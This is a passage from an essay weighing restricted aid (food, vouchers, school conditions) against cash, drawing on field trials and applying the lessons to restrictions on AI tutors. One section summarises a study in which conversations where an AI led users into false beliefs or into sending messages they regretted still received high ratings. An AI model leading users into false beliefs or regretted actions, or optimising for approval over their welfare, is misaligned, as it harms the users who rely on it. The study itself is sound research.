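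People may also choose what to buy with resale in mind. *Comparing Cash and Voucher Transfers in a Humanitarian Context* (Aker, 2014) reports on 474 displaced households in a camp in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A random half received $130 in cash over several months, and the rest received vouchers for the same amount. Voucher holders had to spend each instalment at a one-day fair, and the last two fairs sold only food. Voucher holders were much more likely than cash recipients to buy salt, which keeps well and is easy to resell. The two groups ended up with similar food consumption and assets, partly because voucher holders could resell what they bought.

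### Lower wellbeing

In Kalobeyei, people whose households no longer faced the food-only rule were more satisfied with their lives by 0.18 standard deviations, a moderate effect that depends somewhat on the method. It lost statistical significance when the researchers removed a large set of controls, but regained it when they again controlled for differences between interviewers. Similarly, in another Kenyan study in Leight and Gentilini's review, recipients of cash felt more autonomous and more respected than recipients of other kinds of aid.

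Surprisingly, only 39% of the households with unrestricted money said they preferred it, while 59% saw no difference between the two kinds. Siu and colleagues explain this largely by debt. Almost nine in ten households owed money to the shop where they bought food, and the average debt was more than a month's aid. Shopkeepers usually held their debtors' bank cards as security, withdrew the aid themselves and gave food in return. This effectively reimposed the food-only rule that WFP had lifted, so about 85% of households with unrestricted money were still selling or swapping food at a loss.

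Lifting the rule seemed to help debt-free households more, but there were few of them and they differed from the rest in many ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, an assessor should check whether recipients can use an exit option before counting it as a protection.

### What delivery costs

Delivery costs reduce how much help a budget can buy, even if recipients like the form it comes in. Leight and Gentilini cite four programmes, in Ecuador, Niger, Uganda and Yemen, where delivering a food transfer cost $6 to $11 and delivering cash cost about $3. Most of the transfers were worth around $50. Including the aid itself, cash cost about 15% to 20% less than food, a much larger saving than the 4% gain from vouchers in Cox's Bazar.

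The saving varies a lot between programmes, and most of the figures come from small trials. In Sri Lanka, cash was only about 5% cheaper to deliver. The evidence from the Congo trial is contradictory. Aker concluded that cash was more cost-effective for both the agency and the recipients, but Leight and Gentilini, citing a later version of Aker's paper, put the delivery cost per recipient at $14 for cash and $11 for vouchers.

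The cost of delivering cash also depends on how it is paid. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that the World Food Programme spent 17 cents to deliver each dollar of physical cash in Afghanistan, and 6.7 cents to send a dollar to a mobile phone.

#### Indonesia's move from rice to vouchers

The largest trial was in Indonesia, where the government replaced deliveries of subsidised rice with electronic vouchers for rice and eggs. The programme served more than 3.4 million households, and the government randomised the order in which 105 districts switched. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Food Vouchers*, found that households on the target list received 46% more aid in districts that had switched to vouchers. Among the poorest 15% of households, vouchers lowered the poverty rate by 20% compared with rice deliveries.

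Banerjee and colleagues attribute the fall in poverty to the programme running closer to its design, rather than to freedom of choice, although the vouchers did let people buy better rice and more eggs. The rice and voucher entitlements were worth roughly the same, but if voucher households received no more than their full entitlement, targeted households in the rice districts were getting at most about 68% of theirs. *Food vs. Food Stamps* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found no change in the programme's overall leakage, so most of the improvement seems to have come from sending aid to the right households. Administrative costs also fell, from 4% of the value of the benefits to between 0.75% and 2%.

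The trial is therefore weak evidence about what people lose when their choices are restricted. It also suggests that anyone comparing two versions of an AI tutor should confirm that each version behaved as intended before attributing a difference in results to the restriction.

#### Rwanda's nutrition programme

Delivery can cost much more when the aid consists of training and support. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2021), in *Cash versus Kind*, compared Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme in Rwanda, with cash. Of 248 villages, 74 were randomly assigned to Gikuriro, 100 to cash and 74 to neither. Gikuriro taught families about nutrition, hygiene and farming, organised savings groups, and gave out seeds and small animals. Many of the animals soon fell ill and died.

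Gikuriro cost $142 per participating household. The researchers estimate that even a household that joined every activity received only about $70 worth of training and materials, including about $5 of materials. A cash transfer that cost $145 gave a household $117. Very small cash transfers were less efficient, since it cost $66 to give a household $41.

To make the comparison fair, McIntosh and Zeitlin varied the size of the cash transfers and estimated what cash would have achieved at exactly the cost of the Gikuriro programme, $124 per eligible household, including those that didn't take part. After about a year, household consumption was roughly 19% lower under the programme than it would have been with cash. Spending the same amount on cash would have reduced debts by 73% and raised the value of productive assets, such as tools and livestock, by 30%. The programme roughly doubled savings,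 but paying off debt was probably the better use of the money, because the savings groups paid about 5% interest while loans cost from 22% to more than 60%.

Neither the Gikuriro programme nor cash of equal cost measurably improved children's growth, which was the programme's main purpose. More than half of the eligible households reported receiving training in nutrition or farming, but their health knowledge did not measurably improve. Counting lessons would therefore have made the programme look much more successful than testing what people had learned.

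Some villages received much larger cash transfers, at a cost of $517 per eligible household. The additional money raised consumption and added about half a food group to households' diets on average. Children's height for their age improved by 0.09 standard deviations and their weight by 0.07, although the statistical evidence for these gains is fairly weak. Two of the 1,200 children in these households died, compared with 13 of 2,596 in the villages without aid. McIntosh and Zeitlin report this as a substantial fall in mortality, but there were very few deaths in either group.

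The larger transfer cost about four times as much, so an agency with a fixed budget could give it to only about a quarter as many households. The study also had no $517 version of the nutrition programme, so it can't show whether a better-funded one would have matched the cash. Families had typically received the programme, Gikuriro, for only eight or nine months when the researchers measured the results, compared with about twelve months for the cash. Some benefits of better nutrition may take longer than a year to appear.

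### Recipients who preferred food

Recipients sometimes prefer food to cash. Leight and Gentilini describe a study in India in which a majority of households preferred food. Many respondents mentioned self-control or feared that their household wouldn't use cash well. In Ethiopia, most people in a national programme that paid in both food and cash wanted at least part of their payment in food, especially when food prices were high. Households closer to markets or with more secure food supplies tended to prefer cash.

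These preferences make sense because the standard argument for cash assumes that prices are stable and that people can reach a market with food to buy. When prices rise, food keeps its real value and cash does not. Cash is also less useful to a family that lives far from a market, or whose market has run out of food. J-PAL recommends considering aid in goods where markets are not working, such as after a flood.

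Stated preferences are hard to weigh because people may favour the form of aid they already receive, as many did in Ecuador. Preferences can also depend on who provides the aid. In a study of people in Kenya and the United States that Leight and Gentilini cite, recipients preferred cash to food when the aid came from a charity but were indifferent when it came from the government. An agency that asked only one group, or asked only once, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what people want.

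### Warning signs for an assessor

The clearest sign that a restriction is binding is that people resell the aid at a loss. They accept less than the shop price only if they want the money more than the goods, and the size of the discount indicates how much more.

A low rate of resale is less informative. Almost nobody in Ecuador sold their food, even though households had put nearly a third of it aside. Resale of a particular good can also increase when a restriction is loosened. In Cox's Bazar, about 60% of households in the parcel camps sold at least one of the three main foods, compared with 37% in the voucher camps. But only 12% of households in the parcel camps sold rice, compared with 31% in the voucher camps, where people had chosen extra rice partly because they could trade it. An assessor who tracked only rice would have concluded that the vouchers had made the problem worse.

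Workarounds and unused aid are useful signs when recipients can't sell what they receive. The Congolese households' salt was a workaround, and the uneaten lentils in Cox's Bazar showed that the parcel contained more than people wanted. Students can't sell a maths hint, but an assessor can look for students who reword a homework problem to get the answer out of the tutor, leave halfway through for another chatbot, or request hints they never read. These signs need follow-up, because a student may ignore a hint after solving the problem alone.

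In the model that Carli and colleagues use for Cox's Bazar, a ban on trading would have stopped people from exchanging rice for soap and bus fares, but would not have made them eat more food. Before blocking a workaround like this, a designer should find out what recipients use it to get and whether they could get it another way.

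## Testing the reasons for the restriction

A restriction that recipients would rather do without may still be worth having if it prevents a harm or helps someone else. People defend such restrictions for several unrelated reasons, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. For example, if the reason for giving food instead of cash is that cash tempts people into spending they regret, food aid should help most where self-control is weakest, but self-control doesn't matter if the aim is to keep food prices down. Designers may also restrict an AI because they distrust it, even if its users choose sensibly.

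### Spending that people regret

The case for overriding a choice is strongest when the person making it would later agree with the override. Someone recovering from an addiction may want to stay sober all month and still drink when the money arrives. Giving that person food instead of cash would serve their own ends better, so it is weak paternalism in Dworkin's sense. To test the argument, researchers need to know whether cash leads to more harm than food aid does among the same people, and what else those people do with the cash.

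The most direct evidence comes from *Paternalistic Social Assistance* (Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2025), which used records on about half a million South Carolina adults who were on Medicaid at some point between 1998 and 2019. Many received cash from Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal programme for elderly or disabled people on low incomes. Many received food benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, and some received both. SSI pays on or just before the first of the month. South Carolina paid SNAP benefits on one of 15 dates, depending on the last digit of the recipient's case number. That digit is effectively random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the food benefits from whatever else happens early in the month.

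Emergency visits for drug and alcohol use rose by 20% to 30% in the week after SSI arrived but did not change after SNAP arrived. SSI payments were about four times as large as SNAP benefits, but the researchers calculate that the data would be consistent with equal effects per dollar only if SSI payments were at least eight or nine times as large.

The rise was small in absolute terms, at about five extra visits per 10,000 recipients over the week. More than half of it came from the 13% of recipients who had previously gone to an emergency department for mental illness or substance use. Emergency visits are only a rough guide to consumption, though, since most drinking doesn't lead to a hospital visit.

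The cash also paid for medicine. In the week after SSI arrived, recipients collected 20% to 40% more prescriptions for types of drugs they had not taken in the previous six months. SNAP had no such effect. Medicaid charged patients only $2 to $3.40 per prescription, so some people seem to have delayed treatment until they had a few dollars. There were roughly 40 to 80 extra prescriptions for each extra emergency visit. An evaluator who counted only the emergency visits would have missed this benefit of cash.

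### Why food benefits did not act like cash

In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, Hastings and Shapiro found from shop records that households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra SNAP dollar on eligible food, and much less of each extra dollar of cash. This was true even of households that could have bought the same things with either. The result is surprising because most SNAP households spend more on food than they receive in benefits, so by the standard argument the benefit should free up their other money and work exactly like cash.

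Economists call this mental accounting, treating money differently according to its source or label. People seem to think of SNAP as food money. A restriction's label can therefore change what recipients buy, even if the restriction rules out nothing they would have chosen. But this doesn't always happen. In Mexico's food programme, food and cash generally had the same effects on what people ate.

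Another possible explanation is that recipients had run out of cash by the time SNAP arrived, so they couldn't have bought alcohol that day. Chorniy and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because SNAP had no effect even among SSI recipients who got it in the first ten days of the month, when they were more likely to have cash left. Emergency visits for tumours or infectious diseases also did not rise after SSI payments, which is some evidence against a separate explanation, that cash simply made it easier to get to hospital.

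### Paydays and totals

Research in poorer countries is more reassuring about cash. Evans and Popova, in *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods*, reviewed 19 studies of spending on goods such as alcohol and tobacco, with data from Latin America, Africa and Asia. Almost all the studies found that cash either had no significant effect on this spending or reduced it. Two found significant increases, but these were small and neither study was an experiment. In another 11 studies, researchers asked recipients whether they had spent aid this way, which relies on honest answers.

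The World Bank's *Cash transfers and temptation goods* suggests some reasons why people with more money would not buy more alcohol. For example, programmes may send messages about how families should use the money, and a payment can change who has the most say over household spending.

Both findings can be true because the studies make different comparisons. The South Carolina study compares days within a month, while most of the research in poorer countries compares households with and without cash. Suppose that without cash, a group of people makes eight alcohol-related hospital visits a month, two each week. With cash, they make three visits in the week after payday and one in each of the other three weeks. Comparing weeks would show that visits tripled after payday, while comparing the group with similar people who received no cash would show that cash reduced visits by a quarter, from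 eight to six.

Something similar may happen in the United States. In a randomised trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts, some of the 2,880 participants received $400 a month for nine months. AONL's *Study links cash payments to fewer ED visits*, a news item from an organisation of nurse leaders, reports that recipients made 27% fewer emergency visits, and fewer visits related to substance use. Chorniy and colleagues, however, argue on theoretical grounds that a difference between cash and SNAP around payday implies a difference in their lasting effects. Their argument depends on their model of how people spend and doesn't establish that cash increases total drug and alcohol use.

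The populations also differ. SSI recipients are elderly or disabled, and a small group with earlier problems accounted for most of the rise in visits. An average across ordinary poor households could easily hide such a group. A designer who knows that 13% of recipients are at high risk has a reason to help them, but not necessarily to restrict the other 87%.

If payday is the problem, smaller and more frequent payments might help without limiting what people can buy. In the Rwandan trial that compared a nutrition programme with cash, McIntosh and Zeitlin gave some households a lump sum, some 12 monthly payments and some a choice between the two. Many wanted the monthly payments. But people who had reported trouble controlling their spending, or pressure from others over money, gained no more than anyone else from either monthly payments or the nutrition programme. This is only moderate evidence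 against the self-control argument, because the programme was mostly training and people may not report such problems accurately.

### How much food aid self-control can justify

Chorniy and colleagues also model a government that divides a fixed budget between cash, *y*, and food benefits, *b*. The recipient can buy food, other useful things, or something tempting that does harm later. Two numbers describe the recipient's weaknesses:

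- *β* is the weight the recipient gives to later harm. At *β* = 0.7, they treat a harm of 10 as if it were 7. At *β* = 1, they count it in full.
- *κ* is the strength of their mental accounting. They aim to spend *φy + b* on food, where *φ* is the share of a cash payment they would choose to spend on it. Missing this target by an amount *g* lowers their wellbeing by *κg²*.

If *φ* is 20%, an extra dollar of cash raises the food target by 20 cents, while an extra dollar of food benefits raises it by a full dollar. Someone who takes the target seriously will buy more food with the food benefit than with the cash, and less of everything else, including drink.

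The government wants the outcome that would be best for the recipient if they gave later harm its full weight and did no mental accounting. If *β* is 1, the best policy is all cash. If *β* is below 1, the best policy always includes some food benefits. It also always includes some cash, but only because recipients in the model have no other income and could buy only food without it.

Chorniy and colleagues set *β* at 0.7 and assume that poor self-control makes people spend 7.5 times as much on temptations as they otherwise would. The best SNAP benefit then covers only 9% to 12% of food spending, compared with about 40% in practice. A household that spends $500 a month on food would get $45 to $60 in food benefits instead of $200, with the difference paid in cash. To justify the current amount, self-control problems would have to multiply spending on temptations by about 30. If people readily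 swap food for other ordinary goods, the best amount can fall to zero, because food benefits then mostly displace those goods instead of drink.

Even the multiple of 7.5 may be too high. The researchers took it from the gap in emergency visits between recipients with and without a history of mental illness or substance use. They attribute the whole gap to self-control, but mental illness can bring people to hospital for many other reasons.

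The case for food benefits also depends on who does the mental accounting. If people with poor self-control are the ones who treat SNAP as food money, a modest benefit can steer them without changing anyone else's choices. A tax on alcohol can't do that, because every drinker pays it. But if only people with good self-control think this way, the best food benefit is zero with the paper's numbers. The researchers know of little evidence about which case is closer to the truth. The Becker Friedman Institute, the University of Chicago institute that published the paper, says in its summary that the advantage comes from giving more food benefits to people who struggle with self-control, but in the model the government can't identify those people and gives everyone the same mix.

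A narrower rule may be enough if the harm comes from one kind of spending. Brazil responded to worries about gambling by blocking the use of cards from its cash programme, Bolsa Família, for online betting, rather than by replacing the cash with food. For an AI, the equivalent would be an action restriction aimed at the harmful behaviour.

The model also supports some food benefits if recipients have perfect self-control but the government wants them to eat more than they would choose to, which would be strong paternalism. Chorniy and colleagues suggest that motives like this might explain why SNAP is larger than their self-control argument can justify.

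### What givers want

Some taxpayers and donors would rather give food than cash, and it is their money. Recipients can benefit from this preference if being able to restrict aid leads people to give more. Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025), in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, cite surveys and experiments in which people were more generous when they could restrict aid. For the household in the earlier example, free food that cost 100 was worth 84, so the household is better off with the food if donors would otherwise give only 80 in cash, but not if they would give 90. A designer who uses this argument therefore needs to estimate how much support would disappear without the restriction.

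#### Projecting one's own ideals

Many givers also believe their restrictions are good for the recipient. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied this belief by asking participants to decide which of three options another person could have. Each option paid some money that day and some half a year later, and those that paid more at once paid less overall. When one option paid nothing now and 15 later, 15% of participants withheld an option that paid 2 now and 9 later. Twice as many, 31%, withheld one that paid 4 now and 2 later. Participants could have left the options open and sent advice, but many still restricted the choice, generally believing this would help.

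When the researchers delayed every payment, which removed the lure of immediate money, participants imposed slightly more patience on others than before. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, rather than wanting to protect others from that lure.

Participants who were patient with their own money also imposed more patience on others. If participants had been protecting others from weaknesses they saw in themselves, the impatient ones would have been stricter. The researchers conclude that people act as if their own ideals apply to everyone. Participants did take some account of recipients' feelings, since they were stricter with recipients who were unhappy about being impatient than with those who were content with it.

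Participants also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did. Patient participants set stricter limits than impatient ones, yet both groups expected their limits to affect people about equally often. A designer's confidence that a rule will rarely constrain people is therefore weak evidence that it rarely will.

#### Choosing for people on food aid

In the 2025 experiment, members of the US public decided whether to impose six monthly grocery deliveries on real SNAP recipients or let them choose between the deliveries and gift cards. The cards covered a wide range of goods, including alcohol and tobacco, but not groceries. The researchers estimated the participants' motives from these decisions, then calculated how many would impose food in different circumstances if the cards were worth as much as the food cost.

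| Circumstances | Share who would impose food |
|---|---|
| Motives and beliefs as estimated | 52.1% |
| No concern about recipients' welfare | 44.8% |
| No fixed view about the proper form of aid | 43.9% |
| Accurate beliefs about what recipients want | 29.2% |
| No liking or dislike for limiting others' choices | 28.7% |

Mistaken beliefs made a big difference. Participants overestimated what recipients would pay for the food by more than 50%, and their decisions took away recipients' preferred option more than twice as often as they thought. But they did care what recipients wanted. When they had to pick food or gift cards on a recipient's behalf, information about that person's preferences strongly influenced them.

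Health was not an important motive. Participants were about as likely to impose an ordinary basket of food as a healthy one, although they believed that only the healthy basket would improve recipients' diets. But they became stricter when the researchers gave them information suggesting that recipients spent a lot on alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that AI designers will judge their users well, even if they know them better than these participants knew SNAP recipients. The 2020 paper cites research in which professional advisers tended to steer clients towards the options the advisers chose for themselves. A designer who enjoys working through puzzles may likewise assume that students want hints. A simple check is to write down a guess at what share of students would choose hints over worked examples, then let a sample of students choose. If the guess is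 far off, the designer probably misunderstands whom the rule affects.

### Reasons that do not depend on mistakes

Restrictions can also make sense when recipients know exactly what is good for them. In these cases, recipients' sound choices would not be an objection to the restriction, and a designer needs different evidence to test it.

#### Reaching the people who need help most

A government often can't tell who is in need. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that it could offer help in a form that better-off people don't want, so that they won't claim it.

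Suppose a charity has 1,000 to spend, and 100 poor people and 100 better-off people would all claim cash if it were offered. Each would get 5. The charity could instead serve plain meals that cost 10 per person. A meal is worth 8 to a poor person and 2 to a better-off one, but queueing is as bad as losing 1 for a poor person and 3 for a better-off one. The better-off people stay at home because they would be 1 worse off if they came. Each poor person gains 7, which is more than the 5 they would have got in cash.

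The result holds only if queueing is less of a burden for the people the charity wants to reach. If queueing cost a poor person 4, perhaps because they would miss work, they would gain only 4 and be better off with cash. Currie and Gahvari discuss self-selection alongside low take-up, where people don't claim benefits they could have. To support the argument, an agency has to compare who claims each form of aid, not just how many, since the people who don't claim the restricted form may be the neediest.

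This is rarely a good reason to restrict an AI tutor, because helping one more student takes almost no extra resources. It might apply to an AI that allocates something scarce, such as appointments with a human tutor.

#### Lowering local prices

Giving cash to a whole village can raise prices, while delivering food adds to supply and can lower them. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2010), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, measured the difference in about 200 Mexican villages, which the government had randomly assigned to receive packaged food, cash or no aid.

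In the villages that received food, lower prices gave recipients an extra benefit worth 12% of the aid. In the villages that received cash, higher prices took away about 11% of the aid's value, although this estimate is imprecise. The choice between food and cash therefore made a difference of about 23% of the aid. The effects were larger in remote villages, where shops faced less competition and had more trouble bringing in extra stock. These figures come from a preliminary draft, and the final paper appeared in 2019.

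Recipients probably gained more from this than they lost from the restriction. The parcels contained less food than households ate, but more of some items than they would have bought. Households sold much of this surplus, and the part they ate was worth about 17% of the parcel's value. If they valued that part at half its price, they lost 8.5% of the parcel's value, plus whatever they lost on resale. Another advantage of giving food was that the government paid 25% less for it than shoppers would have.

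When prices fall, much of what shoppers gain is lost by local sellers, who may be poor themselves. The price drop may also fade as shops order less stock. So a designer who relies on this argument needs price data from before and after the aid, including prices paid by people who receive none. The argument applies mainly to AI systems that could affect market prices, such as one that buys for many households in the same town.

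#### Protection against price rises

Food aid can also act as insurance. Suppose rice costs either 1 or 3 a kilo, with equal probability, and a family needs 10 kilos a month. A ration of 10 kilos is worth 10 in a cheap month and 30 in an expensive one, so it is worth 20 on average. A fixed cash payment of 20 has the same average value, but in an expensive month it buys only 6.7 kilos, and the family goes short unless it saved the 10 left over after buying rice in a cheap month.

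According to research by Gadenne and her co-authors, described in the International Growth Centre's *In-kind transfers as insurance*, the ration is better if an extra rupee is worth more to a household when prices are high. They tested this condition with data on more than 500,000 Indian households from 2003 to 2012, using a shortage of calories as a sign that a household badly needed money. When the price of rice rose by 10%, the share of households below the minimum calorie requirement rose by 1.1 percentage points. Poor and rural households accounted for the whole increase.

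India's Public Distribution System weakened the link between food prices and calorie intake, and researchers estimate that a transfer only a third larger than the average would have removed that link. Hirvonen and Hoddinott (2020) found in *Beneficiary views on cash and in-kind payments* that recipients in Ethiopia were keener to receive food when prices were high, and the evidence from India helps explain why.

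The comparison leaves out procurement costs and corruption, so it is not a complete case for rations. In the researchers' model, the best policy is cash that rises with local prices. Governments in developing countries generally can't observe those prices quickly enough, so a ration serves as a substitute. An AI that could track prices village by village would weaken the argument for food rations, if the shops still had food to sell.

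#### Things everyone should have

In 1970 the economist James Tobin proposed "specific egalitarianism", the view that inequality in some goods is less acceptable than inequality in general. People might accept that the rich have better furniture but insist that everyone get medical treatment. If so, a patient's preference for cash is no objection to providing treatment, because the aim is to distribute treatment more equally.

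In a 2025 experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues, people who cared specifically about equality in diet were no keener to impose the healthy basket, which counts against this explanation of food aid. The idea has more support for other services. In experiments by Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin on providing health care and legal aid to poor people, 73% of participants made choices that concern for recipients' welfare couldn't explain. Such choices were less common, but still common, when the researchers used neutral goods for comparison, so some of the effect may have little to do with essential services.

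People can also want everyone to have access to something without wanting everyone to use it. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a related experiment on tenants facing eviction. Participants would pay to offer a tenant a choice between cash and a lawyer instead of cash alone, even if they expected the tenant to take the cash. This supports adding legal help to the options, but not removing the cash.

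A society might reasonably want every child to be able to do basic algebra, though few people would insist that every child receive hints. Specific egalitarianism could justify making algebra part of an AI tutor's goal, but the designer would still need evidence that hints are the best way to teach it.

### What AI users approve of

Developers often rely on users' ratings to judge and train AI models. If people approve of what is good for them, high ratings are a reason to leave them free to choose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that premise in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

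The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone did afterwards. The most common severe risk, forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations.

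The researchers then examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, but those in which users had acted against their values got much lower ones.

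The method partly explains the low ratings, since the signs of harm often included expressions of regret. In about 50 conversations, for example, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or helped with to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't theirs.

This is good evidence that approval at the time is an unreliable measure of welfare, so a designer can't just replace *W*, the recipient's total gain, with ratings. Later regret would be a better measure for the messages, but it would miss many of the false beliefs, because most people who held them never realised anything was wrong.

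The ratings don't show that users preferred the harmful part of a conversation. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. It is also unclear whether training would reinforce the problem. Developers often train AI models with a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. On 360 artificial prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that selecting the replies a standard preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

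The research offers even less support for overriding users. The researchers did not compare Claude with a version that refused such requests or decided what was good for people. They warn that an AI which replaces a user's values with its own may disempower that user, even if it means well. The replies they count as safer include ones that ask for the user's consent or redirect the question to what the user cares about. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

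They also distinguish disempowerment from losing a skill. On their account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. By the same reasoning, whether a tutor disempowers a student by giving the answer would depend on whether the student needs the skill to understand the world or act on their own values. That is more plausible for basic numeracy than for factoring quadratics.

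A trial could test a restriction directly by giving some users an AI that drafts a difficult message on request and others an AI that first asks what they want to get across. A month later, researchers could ask both groups whether they were glad they had sent the message. If a restriction is meant to prevent false beliefs, researchers would also need to check users' beliefs against the facts, since people with false beliefs might still be satisfied.

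## When help depends on behaviour

When help depends on behaviour, people who fail the condition receive nothing. A family that gets cash for sending a daughter to school can spend it freely, but the payments stop if she stops attending. People given a food parcel can't choose what is in it, but they can at least sell the lentils they don't want, even at a loss.

A condition therefore burdens some families much more than others. Families that would have sent their daughter to school anyway lose only the time it takes to prove she attends, while those that can't or won't comply lose the whole benefit.

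### Calculating the trade-off

Suppose a charity pays 100 families and is considering paying only those whose children attend school. Sixty families would send their child anyway, ten would do so only because of the condition, and thirty would not do so either way. Let *m* be the share of families that change their behaviour, *g* the average gain to each of them, *f* the share that fail the condition, *l* the average loss to each of those, and *c* the cost of checking one family. The condition's net gain per family is then:

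*m × g − f × l − c*

If the extra schooling is worth 40 to each of the 10 families that change, the payment is worth 10 to each of the 30 families that lose it, and checking costs 0.5 for each of the 100 families, the condition adds 400, loses 300 and costs 50 to check, for a net gain of 50. If the schooling is worth only 30 to each family that changes, the condition produces a net loss of 50.

The charity also has thirty payments left over. If it gives them to equally poor families elsewhere, the loss of 300 disappears and the condition produces a net gain of 350. But if the families that fail the condition need the money most, giving it to others makes up for only part of the loss.

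The gain *g* is the hardest number to defend. A family that sends its daughter to school only to keep the payment would prefer the payment without the schooling, so by the standard argument for cash, the condition makes the family worse off. The condition does good only if the family's choice was a poor guide to the girl's interests, or if other people benefit from her education.

### Payments to schoolgirls in Malawi

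*Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) compared conditional and unconditional payments in Zomba, a poor district of Malawi. The trial followed 2,284 unmarried girls and young women, aged 13 to 22, who were in school when it began. Random assignment by area put 506 in the conditional group, 283 in the unconditional group and 1,495 in a control group that got no payments.

In 2008 and 2009, households received an average of $10 a month for ten months of each year, about a tenth of a typical Malawian household's consumption. In the conditional group, a girl who attended less than 80% of school days in one month lost the next month's payment. Payments resumed if her attendance recovered.

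| Outcome after two years | Unconditional payments | Conditional payments |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping out of school | Fell 43% as much as with the condition | Fell most |
| Attendance among girls still enrolled, 2009 | No clear change | Up 8 percentage points |
| English reading score | No clear change | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Ever married (18% without payments) | Down 7.9 points | No clear change |
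| Ever pregnant (about 25% without payments) | Down 6.7 points | No clear change |

The condition improved schooling, as its designers would have wanted, although the evidence that it improved English more than plain cash did is fairly weak. Unconditional payments delayed marriage and pregnancy far more than conditional ones, and almost all of that effect was among girls who had left school. Girls in the conditional group stopped receiving money when they left school.

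Girls who stayed in school hardly ever married, so a condition could also have delayed marriage by keeping girls there. The researchers' figures show why that didn't amount to much:

1. Compared with no payments, conditional payments kept about 5.8% of girls in school who would otherwise have left.
2. Being in school lowered a girl's chance of marrying by about 50 percentage points, so this route should have reduced marriage by about 2.9 points overall.
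3. About 40% of girls in the unconditional group left school, and marriage among them was more than 20 points lower than among other girls who left. This route should have reduced marriage by at least 8 points.

The second and third steps compare girls by whether they left school, which the payments themselves could have influenced, so the figures are approximate.

Baird and colleagues estimate that 61% of girls would have stayed in school with unconditional payments, 8% would have stayed only with the condition, and 31% would have left either way. With *m* at 0.08 and *f* at 0.31, the condition breaks even only if each girl who stayed because of it gained nearly four times what each girl who failed it lost. This excludes the cost of checking, which the researchers put at a few cents per dollar, and any use of the money saved. Girls in the conditional group received an average of 14.1 of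 20 payments, compared with 17.9 in the unconditional group.

A funder who cared only about enrolment should still choose the condition, because a conditional payment of $5 a month raised enrolment as much as an unconditional payment of more than $10 to the parents. But Baird and colleagues say that policymakers should identify what families are getting wrong, or who else benefits, before imposing a condition. They found no evidence of conflict between girls and their parents over schooling, which is a common justification for conditions. The case for a condition was also weaker for girls aged 16 or over, because it had no advantage in English for them and unconditional cash had a larger effect on marriage.

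The researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion about enrolment if they had relied on what the girls told them. The girls' answers suggested that unconditional payments added 0.41 terms of school and conditional payments only 0.23, but teachers' reports showed a larger gain from conditional payments. School registers showed that 17% of the girls without payments who said they were enrolled in one term of 2009 had never attended. Girls in the conditional group exaggerated about half as often, perhaps because they knew that someone was checking.

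### After the payments stopped

Most of these differences had disappeared by 2012. In *When the Money Runs Out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) interviewed the same young women more than two years after the last payment. Marriages and pregnancies in the unconditional group had jumped as soon as the money stopped, and the group no longer differed from the others in how many had married or had children. Those who had married had done so about half a year later, on average, than married women in the other groups. The conditional group's advantage in schooling was no longer detectable, although the data don't rule out a small lasting gain.

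The follow-up therefore lowers the estimates of both what girls lost by failing the condition and what others gained by meeting it. One possible exception is that children born to women in the unconditional group during the programme were taller for their age than children in the group without payments. Women in the unconditional group had kept receiving money through pregnancy, whereas most pregnant women in the conditional group would have left school and lost it. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, because the payments also affected who had children and when.

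The lasting gains were among girls who had left school before the trial. Conditional payments brought many of them back. By 2012 they had completed 0.6 more years of school than similar girls without payments, were 10.7 percentage points less likely to have married, and had about 10% fewer children. Their earnings, health and household consumption had not improved. This group was offered only conditional payments, so the trial can't show whether unconditional payments would have worked as well.

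### A label instead of a condition

The unconditional payments in Malawi still came with some encouragement to attend school. Girls who received them often had friends whose attendance the programme checked, and they understood that its purpose was education. Some of the effect on enrolment may have come from that understanding.

A trial in Morocco tested the message more directly. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) compared two versions of Tayssir, a government cash programme, across 318 rural school districts. The government wanted more rural children to finish primary school. In 179 districts, a child who missed school more than four times in a month lost that month's payment. In another 80, families kept the money whether or not the child attended, but parents had to sign up at the school with the headmaster. Flyers there showed pupils at their desks,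 with a line about not leaving a child's seat empty. The remaining 59 districts got no payments. The payments were small, about 5% of an average household's consumption.

Labelled payments did at least as well as conditional ones at keeping children in school and bringing back those who had left. Over two years, about 7.6% of pupils dropped out in districts without payments, compared with about 2.5% in districts with either kind of payment. Among children who had already left school, 15% were back by the end of the second year without payments, about 27% with labelled payments and 21% to 22% with conditional ones. The difference between the two kinds of payment was largest for girls, whose return rate rose by 11 to 14 percentage points with labelled payments and by at most about 4 with conditional ones.

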